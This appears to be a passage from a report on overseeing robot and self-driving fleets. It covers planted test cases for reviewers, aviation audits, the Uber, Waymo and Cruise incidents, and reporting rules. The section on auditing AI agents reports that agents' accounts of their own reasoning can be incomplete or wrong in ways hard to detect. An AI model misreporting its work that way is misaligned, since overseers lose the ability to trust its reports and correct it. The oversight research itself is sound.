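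Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners had seen at one European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores on these images with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item in a covert test.

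But screeners found only 79 percent of the items in the covert tests, a smaller share than they found of the planted images. So a company whose reviewers catch 90 percent of planted failures can't assume they catch 90 percent of real ones. Scores at the airport also rose over the four years. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the planted images, since the airport replaced as few as a tenth of those images each year.

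Scoring an individual reviewer takes many planted cases. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 per screener were enough for a first indication of who performed better, but that decisions affecting someone's job needed more than 200 on average. A fleet reviewer who examines 600 trips a month, 3 percent of them planted, would see 18 planted cases a month and take more than five months to reach 100. Ten such reviewers together would see 180 in one month, enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about six percentage points.

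The company can use that rate to correct its estimate of the robots' failures. Suppose reviewers find 3 failures in 6,000 trips and catch 60 percent of planted ones. The best estimate is then 5 failures, or 1 in 1,200 trips. Because the reviewers found so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 6,000. If real failures are harder to spot than planted ones, as at the airport, the estimate is also too low.

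Planted cases have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images. The screeners judged that 34 percent contained a visible flaw or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 percent when the item had been added to loose objects in a tray, but 8 percent when it had been added to a bag. A robot company that pasted a simulated cyclist into a video could have the same problem, and its reviewers might learn to look for bad editing. The company could reuse recordings of real failures instead, but reviewers may remember them.

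Planting also changes how people search. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, students looking for rare letters found 75.6 percent of them when the researchers had mixed in planted ones and 68.0 percent when they had not, with no increase in false alarms. In another experiment, planting did not improve detection of a kind of letter that was never planted. This is a serious limit for robots, because the most important failure may be one that nobody has seen before, whereas weapons come in fairly stable categories. Reviewers who practise on cases where a robot missed a van may get no better at noticing that it missed a worker with a stop sign.

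Chen and Howe got a less favourable result when they compared planted cases with having two people read every image, which took about the same total work. Planted cases raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 percent, and participants found more of the real targets but also reported more targets that weren't there. The experiments gave no convincing evidence that participants had become better at telling images with a target from images without one. They were small, with seven pairs of initial readers in each, and used students and artificial images.

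False alarms matter less in a review than in live supervision, because a needless report takes a second reviewer only a few minutes to check. A company may therefore want its reviewers to err towards suspicion.

### What reviews have achieved in aviation

The best-known success is at Continental Airlines, which audited its flights in 1996, gave every pilot a course on managing errors, and repeated the audit in 2000. Klinect and colleagues quote the airline's manager of human factors training, who reported 70 percent fewer unstable approaches (those that failed to meet the criteria for a stable descent). In later slides, Continental Airlines (2006) reported 60 percent fewer unstable approaches and 70 percent fewer checklist errors. The definition of an unstable approach may differ between the two accounts, or the figures may be mixed up in one of them.

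According to the slides, flight data confirmed the improvement in approaches. This matters because crews may fly more carefully with an observer in the cockpit, while the recorders run on every flight. But Continental had no comparison group, and other things may have changed at the airline in those four years. Training presumably produced much of the improvement, with the audit showing where it was needed. Such audits are voluntary in the United States, and under the FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006) an airline doesn't have to share its results with the regulator, so we may hear more about the audits that went well.

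Flight-data monitoring covers far more flights. The US Congress's audit office, the GAO, concluded in *Aviation Safety* (1997) that airlines' early experience showed its potential to improve safety. The Flight Safety Foundation later reported that, in a programme for business jets, the share of flights with a recorded event, such as descending too fast, fell from 20.7 percent in the second quarter of 2008 to 12.8 percent in the second half of 2009. This is a drop of 38 percent, but it starts from a bad quarter. The drop is 19 percent when measured from the average between the programme's start and the end of 2008, which was 15.8 percent.

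Darby (2013) reports that event rates continued to fall up to 2011, when unstable approaches reached their lowest rate in six years. More operators had joined by then, so part of the fall could reflect who was taking part. Even after years of measurement, there was still concern that crews were landing from unstable approaches instead of going around for another attempt. An analysis by the Flight Safety Foundation linked higher rates of unstable approaches in summer to a "disconnected" flow of safety information to crews, which suggests that a review does little if its findings don't reach the people concerned.

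All this makes it plausible that regular review improves how people work, but the aviation figures count errors and exceeded limits rather than accidents. They also come from pilots flying an aircraft, so they don't measure whether people supervising a machine keep checking it.

### Auditing AI agents after the event

AI agents carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. Passi and Singh think their work needs to be audited afterwards, but doubt that most people can do this with the records they get. They cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to work out which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer the question, and the log was 7,230 words long. In other systems, the relevant information is scattered across plans, lists of actions and stored memory.

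Passi and Singh advise against relying on a summary from the agent, because agents' accounts of their own reasoning can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. They want developers to design records that connect each result to the steps behind it, and organisations that use agents to get access to incident records and independent review of them.

Their evidence comes from fieldwork in a laboratory and from other people's studies, so it shows how auditing can fail but not how often. Robots are easier to audit in that a reviewer can see on video that a van was coming. Finding out why the robot didn't stop is much harder, and the problems with long logs and unreliable explanations apply there too. A fleet review could therefore produce a good estimate of how often robots fail without finding a cause the company can fix.

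### Does periodic review counter complacency?

The strongest case for periodic review is its value to the organisation. A supervisor can become complacent on a quiet shift without deciding to, but a review schedule of 1,000 crossings a month stays the same after a quiet month unless a manager cuts it. Random samples also include trips on which nobody reported a problem, so managers get some evidence about failures that supervisors and software missed.

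It is less clear that review makes live supervisors look more often. If review shows that failures are rarer than supervisors thought, they may reasonably look less. They may also leave problems to the reviewers, as people sometimes do when they share a task. Reviewers can also become complacent and click through hundreds of clean recordings, which may go unnoticed unless test cases are planted among them. The car in Tempe had a camera facing the operator, but such footage can help correct problems only if somebody watches it.

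None of the studies cited here tested whether periodic review reduces complacency about a fleet of robots. The nearest evidence is indirect. Continental's pilots made fewer errors after an audit and new training, airport screeners' scores on planted items predict how well they find real ones, and people in Bahner and colleagues' experiment checked an automatic aid more carefully after seeing it fail. The claim that periodic review reduces complacency is reasonable for managers but still unproven for live supervisors.

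A company with several teams of remote supervisors could test it over a year. It would assign the teams at random to one of three conditions:

- **Review:** reviewers examine a random sample of the team's trips each month and show the team and its managers every failure they find, including those the supervisors missed.
- **Training:** the team spends the same amount of time on general safety training.
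- **Ordinary work:** nothing changes.

At the start, after six months and after a year, the researchers would insert simulated failures into the supervisors' live video without affecting any real robot. Some of these should be kinds of failure that the review had never shown. The researchers would record how many failures each supervisor caught, how often she looked at each robot and how often she intervened needlessly. To measure overtrust directly, they would also ask managers to estimate the fleet's failure rate and compare the answers with the findings of an independent panel that didn't know which team was which.

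Using simulated failures keeps the experiment to a manageable size. If supervisors normally catch 60 percent of them and review raises this to 75 percent, about 150 simulated failures per condition would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, provided the results were independent. One person's results tend to be similar, so a more realistic number is about 430 per condition, or 22 supervisors with 20 failures each. Assigning whole teams to each condition, instead of individuals, would raise the number further. With real failures instead, detecting a fall from 1 in 2,000 trips to 1 in 4,000 would take about 94,000 reviewed trips per condition, even if reviewers missed no failures.

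If the review teams still caught most of the simulated failures after a year while the other teams had got worse, review would have countered complacency in live supervision. If they did no better than the training teams, the extra attention may have mattered more than the findings. If only the managers' estimates improved, the reviews would still be worth continuing, but the company could not rely on them to help supervisors catch the next failure in time.

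## How an organisation turns findings into changes

A company can learn from a fleet review how often its robots fail, but the failures continue until somebody changes the robots, the places they work or the way people supervise them. If a reviewer finds a recording of a van braking hard and stopping a metre short of a delivery robot, several other people have to act on her finding before the robots behave differently.

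### From a near miss to a checked change

A complete feedback loop has eight steps:

1. The robot records the crossing, including the seconds before the van appears.
2. A reviewer, a supervisor or a bystander reports it to somebody who can act on it.
3. An analyst sorts it by how bad it could have been. A van that stops a metre short belongs with the collisions, even though nobody got hurt.
4. Investigators find out why the robot set off and whether other robots would have done the same.
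5. Somebody with the authority to restrict or stop the fleet decides what the robots may do in the meantime.
6. Engineers change the software, or managers change the routes, the weather limits or the staffing.
7. Somebody checks on real crossings that the failure has become rarer and that the change hasn't caused a new one.
8. The company tells its supervisors what went wrong, what is different now and what they should still watch for.

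An organisation often has to decide what to do with the fleet before the investigation is finished. If engineers need six weeks to find the cause of a fault, somebody has to decide on the first day whether robots keep crossing the road where it occurred. Once the fault seems to be gone, it is easy to skip telling the supervisors about it. But supervisors who never hear about the fault will trust the robot as if it had never happened, and those who saw it may keep watching for it after it is gone.

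### Safety as a problem of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, offers a general explanation of why such loops fail. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when no part breaks. A controller, which may be a person or a program, needs a goal, a way to act on the system, a model of the system's current state, and information that keeps the model accurate. A controller with a wrong model will do the wrong thing while appearing to do its job well. For example, a manager who wrongly believes that her robots detect vans in heavy rain will send them out on wet nights, which would be sensible if she were right.

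Some controllers also control other controllers. The software steers the robot, the supervisor can overrule the software, managers decide how many robots the supervisor watches, and a regulator can limit what the managers do. Instructions pass down through these levels, and information has to pass back up. In these terms, a controller overtrusts the robot when the controller's model makes the robot look safer than it is, which can happen at any level.

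Leveson's account fits almost any accident too easily after the event, because investigators can nearly always find somebody who misunderstood the system. It is more useful as a list of things to check beforehand: who controls what, what they believe about it, and how they would find out if they were wrong.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, with one operator behind the wheel, when it hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. It also had no way to predict that a pedestrian would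 cross outside a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then delay emergency braking for one second, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. It gave the operator no warning during that second. After the delay, the hardest braking Uber allowed could not prevent the collision, and for that situation Uber had programmed only a gradual slowdown and an audible alert. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman at 39 miles an hour (63 km/h) and killed her.

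The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, but Uber's setup switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

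That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. For 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same road. Her last look began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

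Until the autumn of 2017, a second person sat beside the driver in Uber's cars to note unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a tablet that made this task simpler, and removed the second person so it could run more cars. But the driver had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

Several of Uber's controllers, in Leveson's sense, were working from a wrong model of the system. Each decision relied on a safeguard that another decision had weakened. The braking delay made some sense if an alert operator was ready to take over, as did having a single operator if the software could handle most emergencies.

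### Where Uber's loop broke

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing causes. Its findings show a weakness at every step of the loop.

| Step | What Uber had | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Record | A camera facing the operator | Supervisors rarely watched the video |
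| Report | A request that operators report themselves and each other | She worked alone, so no colleague could see her phone |
| Sort | A rule that put phone use in the most serious class of offence | Only half of the known offenders lost their jobs, although the rule called for dismissal |
| Investigate | Spot-checks of the video | They were infrequent and usually followed a reported offence |
| Decide | A head of operations who was also responsible for safety | He or she had no background in safety management |
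| Change | Training that prepared operators for jaywalkers | The software still could not predict jaywalking |
| Verify | Records of the offences that spot-checks found | No record of how many checks found nothing |
| Tell | A phone ban, explained in training | It was part of a larger booklet, and operators did not sign it separately |

Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's video checks identified 18 operators who had broken its rule on phone use. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber kept records only of checks that found an offence, so without the total number of checks it could not tell whether phone use was rare or widespread. Treating each case as one person's misconduct also made it easier to miss that the cases had a shared cause, because the job itself encouraged people to stop watching.

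Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash. Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which measured whether she watched the road. Checking would have taken little effort. A supervisor who looked at ten random, widely spaced frames from a trip like her last one would have had a 98 percent chance (1 − 0.66^10) of seeing her looking down in at least one. Because a glance at the tablet could look much the same, the supervisor would then have had to watch more of the video.

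The jaywalking problem was a different kind of breakdown, in which one part of the company prepared operators for a danger that another part had left out of the software. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and their training included motorised dummies that did so.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles an hour. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and let the software brake hard even if that could only make a collision less severe. The software could now predict jaywalking, and it kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with the new version, the car started braking more than four seconds before the original moment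 of impact and avoided the woman.

The company also put a second person back in the car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera system that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. The system sent a report to a supervisor at the same time, so reviews no longer depended on a colleague's complaint. A new safety department, separate from the development teams, took over operator training, and any employee could now ask for testing to stop.

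The NTSB judged that these changes began to address the problems. The simulation was good evidence that Uber had fixed this particular failure, but replaying a known crash can't show how software handles an unfamiliar one. The investigation also didn't measure whether operators watched the road better. Uber expected to need until 2024 to set up a full safety management system, but agreed in December 2020 to sell the self-driving unit to Aurora.

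### Waymo's school-bus fix

Waymo's feedback loop worked much better than Uber's until the step of checking the fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, traces the fault to a software release from August 2025. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on while its lights were still flashing.

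| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo installs the new release on most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known case, which Waymo's own monitoring picks up |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee orders an urgent software fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix, a few cars at a time |
| 20 November | Austin's school district demands a pause during school-run hours |
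| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 11, 13 and 19 December | Further violations in Austin |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Further violations in Austin |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix worked |

Waymo took 38 days to get from the first known case to a decision, and 56 to update every car. Its engineers looked for a cause after noticing that such cases were becoming more common, a trend that a fleet's records are meant to reveal. But outsiders were finding the problem too. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists media reports as the reason for the October investigation, and school buses in Austin had their own cameras.

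The December recall covered 3,067 vehicles but did not change any of them, because they had all received the fix by 17 November. Violations "after the recall" are therefore better described as violations after the November update.

The district thought the fix had failed even earlier. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo assured the district in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Waymo had only started installing the fix on 5 November, so some of the cars in those five violations may still have been running the old software. If so, the violations show that Waymo reassured the district too early, but not that the fix failed.

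Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November. The other violations the district counted may have had different causes, which fixing this fault would not necessarily remove. One such cause was a remote agent's wrong answer on 12 January. A company can therefore repair the fault it found without solving the problem people reported. To verify the repair, it has to count how often cars pass stopped buses for any reason.

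The recall report mentions "successful validation" before the rollout but does not describe the tests. In early December, after the rollout, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours of testing, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo told a local television station that it had collected data on various light patterns and conditions. The session would have been more useful before Waymo said it had solved the problem.

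### Did the violations become rarer?

Waymo said in January that it had seen "material improvement" since the update, but the public figures from Austin were too small to confirm this. The district had been recording about 1.5 violations a week, so without any improvement about 7.5 would have been expected in the roughly five school weeks from 17 November to 14 January. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) and the NTSB together list at least five. Even at the old rate, there would be about a one-in-four chance of five or fewer.

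Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) also reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses. That may be true, since Austin's police had issued more than 7,000 citations for passing school buses. But those citations cover far more driving than Waymo's cars had done, and neither side published a rate per encounter with a bus.

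An assistant chief of the district's police made a different comparison, noting that about 98 percent of people cited in the first semester did not get a second citation. This is unfair to Waymo as a measure of how well its cars drive, because a fleet meets many more buses than one driver does, but it is a better criticism of the company's feedback loop. Waymo can change every car at once, so each violation should have helped to prevent the next one anywhere in the fleet.

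The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked on NHTSA's behalf whether Waymo had stopped or planned to. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo refused.

The best argument for refusing is that a pause might injure more people than it protected. Waymo says its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do, and a pause would send its passengers back to human-driven cars for eight hours a day, including both rush hours. However, an overall average can't show that the cars were safe around children getting off a bus, and Waymo could have considered a narrower measure, such as avoiding streets with bus stops at those times.

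In November 2026 Waymo said that it had received no citations since March, The Straits Times reports. At Austin's earlier rate, there would have been about 30 violations in those roughly 20 school weeks, so chance can't explain the difference. By the rule of three, the rate has probably fallen by at least 90 percent, provided that the cameras still catch violations and Waymo's cars still meet as many buses. Something Waymo did after January probably worked, even if the earlier November update was not enough.

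NHTSA's new inquiry, which is still open, covers 2,895 vehicles and will examine both the fix and the causes of the later incidents. The agency says most of the incidents happened after the November update. The district's early counts show the opposite, so NHTSA presumably knows of cases from other cities or later months.

### What Cruise told others after its crash

A company can also fail to pass on information after it has found out what happened. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

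Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had handled the information. The firm reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials the day after the crash. Managers planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". Connection problems kept some officials from seeing the video properly, and the Cruise staff in the meetings did not mention the dragging. The company also kept giving journalists an account that omitted the dragging.

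The law firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. Its findings call for some caution because Cruise was its client, and the company later admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. Whatever Cruise's motive, the officials deciding whether its cars could stay on the road misunderstood what the cars might do after a collision. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to a crash, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

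### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army and Navy have taught their crews to supervise similar air-defence systems in different ways. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, both of which can detect, classify and fire at targets automatically.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. The crews could intervene, but their training gave them little reason to think they would need to. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied the shootdowns, argued in 2017 that training still relied too much on routine drills and did too little to develop expert judgement.

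Aegis crews set rules in advance for what the system may do in each mission, and the ship's captain is responsible for them. This requires officers to think before an emergency about how the automation will behave, and they usually leave the decision to fire to a person. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The system's data correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The Navy responded with a long research programme on how teams make decisions under stress, and used it to develop new training and displays.

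The comparison makes it plausible that training and doctrine affect overtrust, but an Army battery and a warship differ in other ways that could also explain the results. The battery that shot down the Tornado, for example, lacked some of its communications equipment. The Navy's approach hasn't prevented all such mistakes either. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, though both crew members survived.

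### How feedback loops decay

A feedback loop that works after an accident may stop working a few years later, partly because of production pressure. The researcher Jens Rasmussen argued in 1997 that the pressure to save money and effort gradually pushes an organisation towards the limits of safe operation. Managers can measure what each step saves, but they usually can't see the loss of safety. When Uber removed the second operator, for example, it could count the extra cars on the road but not the crashes that operator would have prevented.

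People also get used to deviations that do no immediate harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing seven astronauts. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, which the designers had not intended to happen at all. Because the shuttles kept returning safely, engineers and managers came to accept the damage. NASA reformed its safety organisation after the accident, but then grew used to pieces of foam breaking off the fuel tank. In 2003 one of these pieces damaged the shuttle Columbia, leading to the deaths of its seven astronauts.

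Better recording alone would not have saved Challenger, because NASA's staff had already seen and discussed the O-ring damage on earlier flights. They took each safe return as evidence that the damage was tolerable. A supervisor may reason in a similar way when a robot brakes late but nothing happens.

When people fear blame, they report fewer mistakes, so less information enters the feedback loop. Amy Edmondson found in 1996 that hospital units with better-regarded nurse managers had higher recorded rates of drug errors. The most likely explanation was that nurses in those units were more willing to report mistakes. Her study covered only eight units, but it gives companies a reason to be cautious about rewarding supervisors for low incident counts, since the counts may fall because supervisors have stopped reporting.

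An Uber operator who admitted to looking at her phone would have risked her job. Dismissal may still be right for an operator who watches television while supervising a car, but it gives others a reason to hide less serious lapses. The company therefore needs a way to find those lapses that doesn't depend on operators admitting them.

### An independent safety authority

The manager responsible for launching a service on time shouldn't be the only person who can decide that it is safe enough. In the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which Leveson cites as a success, the manager of a submarine programme can choose only among options that a separate technical authority has approved, and a third group audits the work. The Navy started SUBSAFE after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. Between 1915 and 1963, it lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. Since SUBSAFE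 began, it has lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which the programme had not certified.

The 58 years without a similar loss are better evidence than most safety programmes have, although other improvements in submarines and training must have contributed, and a submarine's design changes far more slowly than a robotaxi's software.

A safety department needs more than formal independence. NASA set up a headquarters safety office after the Challenger accident, but the board that investigated the loss of Columbia found that NASA's safety staff still got their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. A robot company's safety department would need its own budget, direct access to the fleet's records, and the power to restrict the robots without asking the head of operations.

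### Protected reporting

Supervisors know about some near misses that no camera captures, such as misreading the screen but happening to press the right button. They are more likely to report these if the company promises not to punish honest mistakes.

American aviation adopted confidential incident reporting after an airliner hit a mountain near Washington in 1974, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an approach instruction. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the other airline. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others and shared the lessons across the industry. NASA is a suitable recipient because it cannot punish anyone. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional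 violations if the person responsible reports them within ten days.

In 2001 Denmark passed a law that made aviation reports confidential and protected the people who filed them. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Flying can't have become that much more dangerous in a year, so almost all of these events would previously have gone unreported.

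This is strong evidence that protection produces more information, but much weaker evidence that it prevents accidents, because prevention also requires somebody to read the reports and act on them. A company can't calculate a failure rate from voluntary reports, because nobody knows how many people stayed silent. The reports are most useful for finding kinds of failure that the company had not thought to look for.

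### Stop rules set in advance

Managers find it easier to agree on a limit before they know what they would lose by enforcing it. Once cars are earning money and a fix is nearly ready, managers will usually have a reason to wait for another week of data.

Before the November update, Waymo and the school district could have agreed that if cars committed two or more violations in the first four school weeks after the rollout, Waymo would stop driving near school buses until it had found the cause. If violations continued at 1.5 a week despite the update, this rule would trigger a pause 98 percent of the time. If the update cut violations by 90 percent, there would be a 12 percent chance of an unnecessary pause. The violations on 11 and 13 December would have triggered the rule about a month before the remote agent's wrong answer. Such a rule is easier to devise now that the dates are known,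 but the calculation requires only the old violation rate, which the district had.

A stop rule also needs enforcement. Airlines commonly require pilots to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable below a set height. In 2017 the Flight Safety Foundation reported that crews did so in only about 3 percent of unstable approaches. Most of the other landings ended safely, which probably taught pilots that they could ignore the rule. A robot company could make such violations less common by having its software apply the restriction automatically and allowing only the safety department, not the operations manager, to lift it.

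## What regulators and courts require operators to report and correct

A company that sets its own stop rule can also change it. It holds nearly all the data about its robots, earns more when the fleet grows, and decides which events count as failures. Uber recorded only the checks that caught an operator breaking the rules, and Cruise's account of the San Francisco crash left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. An outside authority can demand missing figures, compare companies, and restrict a fleet when its managers would rather wait.

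A regulator mostly sees what the law requires companies to report, and sees it later than they do. If a report can lead to a penalty, the company has a reason to define reportable events narrowly. A regulator that relies on the resulting figures may overtrust the robots too.

### Who has to report what

The table compares five sets of rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rules | What companies report | How soon | To whom | What the authority can do |
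|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order (in force) | Crashes | Five days if serious, otherwise the next month | NHTSA | Investigate, require a recall, fine |
| California's rules for commercial driverless fleets (adopted in April 2026) | Crashes, stranded cars, mileage, police notices | Federal deadlines for crashes, 72 hours for police notices, quarterly for the rest | California DMV | Restrict, suspend or revoke the permit |
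| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (not fully in force) | Whatever the detailed regulations specify | Set by those regulations | Transport secretary | Fine, order corrections, suspend or withdraw authorisation |
| UN regulation on automated driving (adopted in June 2026) | "Critical" and "significant" occurrences | While the vehicles are in service | Vehicle-approval authority | Withdraw approval |
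| EU AI Act (high-risk duties postponed) | Serious incidents | 15 days, or 10 after a death | National market-surveillance authority | Order a correction, withdrawal or recall |

### The American crash reports

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* describes the federal order, which gives a company five days to report a crash if somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or the vehicle hits a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. The order applies if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. It covers driver-assistance systems as well as driverless cars, but companies have to file monthly reports of less serious crashes only for driverless cars.

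NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025. It extended the one-day deadline for reporting the most serious crashes after finding that the deadline kept companies' staff on call at weekends, although its own follow-up often began days later. That change probably did little harm. Dropping the monthly "nothing to report" statement may matter more, because when a company files nothing, it may have had no crashes or may have failed to report them. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises the decision that companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because the car needed towing. In 2026 NHTSA asked for approval to continue the order for three more years.

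The public can learn of a supervisor's mistake through the order if the mistake ends in a crash. Tesla's collisions under remote control are public because Tesla had to report them. But the order does not require a report when a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, because that is not a crash. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation after seeing media coverage.

### California's attempt to count more than crashes

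California used to require companies testing automated cars to report "disengagements", occasions when the car left self-driving mode. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the department dropped these reports because they mixed routine and precautionary takeovers with real failures. The reports also gave companies an incentive to have test drivers intervene later, since this could improve their figures.

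California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the replacement reports, which cover system failures, hard braking, stranded vehicles and mileage. Hard braking is the closest of these to a count of near misses. A company submits a year of braking events from its tests when it applies for a permit. However, California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which contains the rules for commercial services, doesn't require the company to report hard braking on trips with paying passengers.

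Even during testing, the duty covers only roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles an hour (56 km/h). SFMTA (2025), San Francisco's transport agency, objected that the city has almost no such roads, although it has had more automated driving than anywhere else in California. It also noted that hard braking can show either excellent driving or a failure to anticipate danger.

California's proposed definition of an immobilised car leaves out most remote assistance. The DMV's *Modified Regulatory Text Article 3.7 Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of the testing rules, counts a car as immobilised if it stops in an active traffic lane and can't continue until somebody drives it, either on the spot or remotely. A car that gets moving again on a remote agent's advice doesn't count. The report on an immobilised car would have to mention any earlier attempt to free it by remote assistance,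 so the regulator would learn about remote assistance mainly when it had failed.

SFMTA had warned about this gap in a letter in December 2025, noting that a car could wait 10, 20 or 30 minutes for remote help without its company counting it as immobilised. Two days later, the power failure left Waymo's cars waiting at dark junctions. Under the January definition, a car that waited there for an agent's confirmation and then drove on would not appear in the figures.

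An earlier version of the rules included a section on disengagements, later deleted, that would have covered cases in which a remote driver or assistant stepped in to drive a test car or bring it to a safe stop, even if the car had not requested help. It would not have covered ordinary advice, such as telling a car which lane is blocked by cones.

The state closed one important gap. San Francisco's county transportation authority had complained that a draft of the rules didn't require commercial fleets to report mileage, which is needed to calculate crash rates (SFCTA, 2025). The adopted rules require mileage reports every quarter. Companies must also file a report if they had no stranded vehicles, so that a missing report isn't mistaken for a clean record.

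Police can now send a company a notice when they see one of its cars break a traffic law. The company must forward the notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The department could therefore learn that a car had passed a school bus even if there was no crash, but only if an officer saw it and had time to fill in the form. SFMTA feared that requiring a long written description would discourage officers. It also asked for companies to report citations from automatic cameras, which would have been useful in a case like Austin's, where the buses had cameras.

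California's strongest tool is its power to restrict a fleet in response to what it learns. The department can cut the fleet's size, keep it off certain roads or out of certain weather, or require a person in the car. The freeway ban on Waymo in November 2026 is one such restriction. To get a restriction lifted, the company must submit data describing how it has addressed the problem, so a single process links the report, the department's decision, the company's change and the check on that change. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) warns that the rules may not last in their present form, since the Teamsters union has promised to sue and some politicians have promised to overturn them.

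### Britain, the UN and the EU

The UK Automated Vehicles Act puts responsibility on the company that gets a self-driving vehicle authorised. For trips without anyone in charge on board, it also puts responsibility on a licensed operating company. Both will have to share safety information. Withholding it or giving false information can be a crime, including for a responsible senior manager, and the penalty is heavier if somebody dies or is seriously injured. The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them rather than assign blame. The government has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. The detailed regulations will largely determine whether the authorities learn of near misses and remote interventions.

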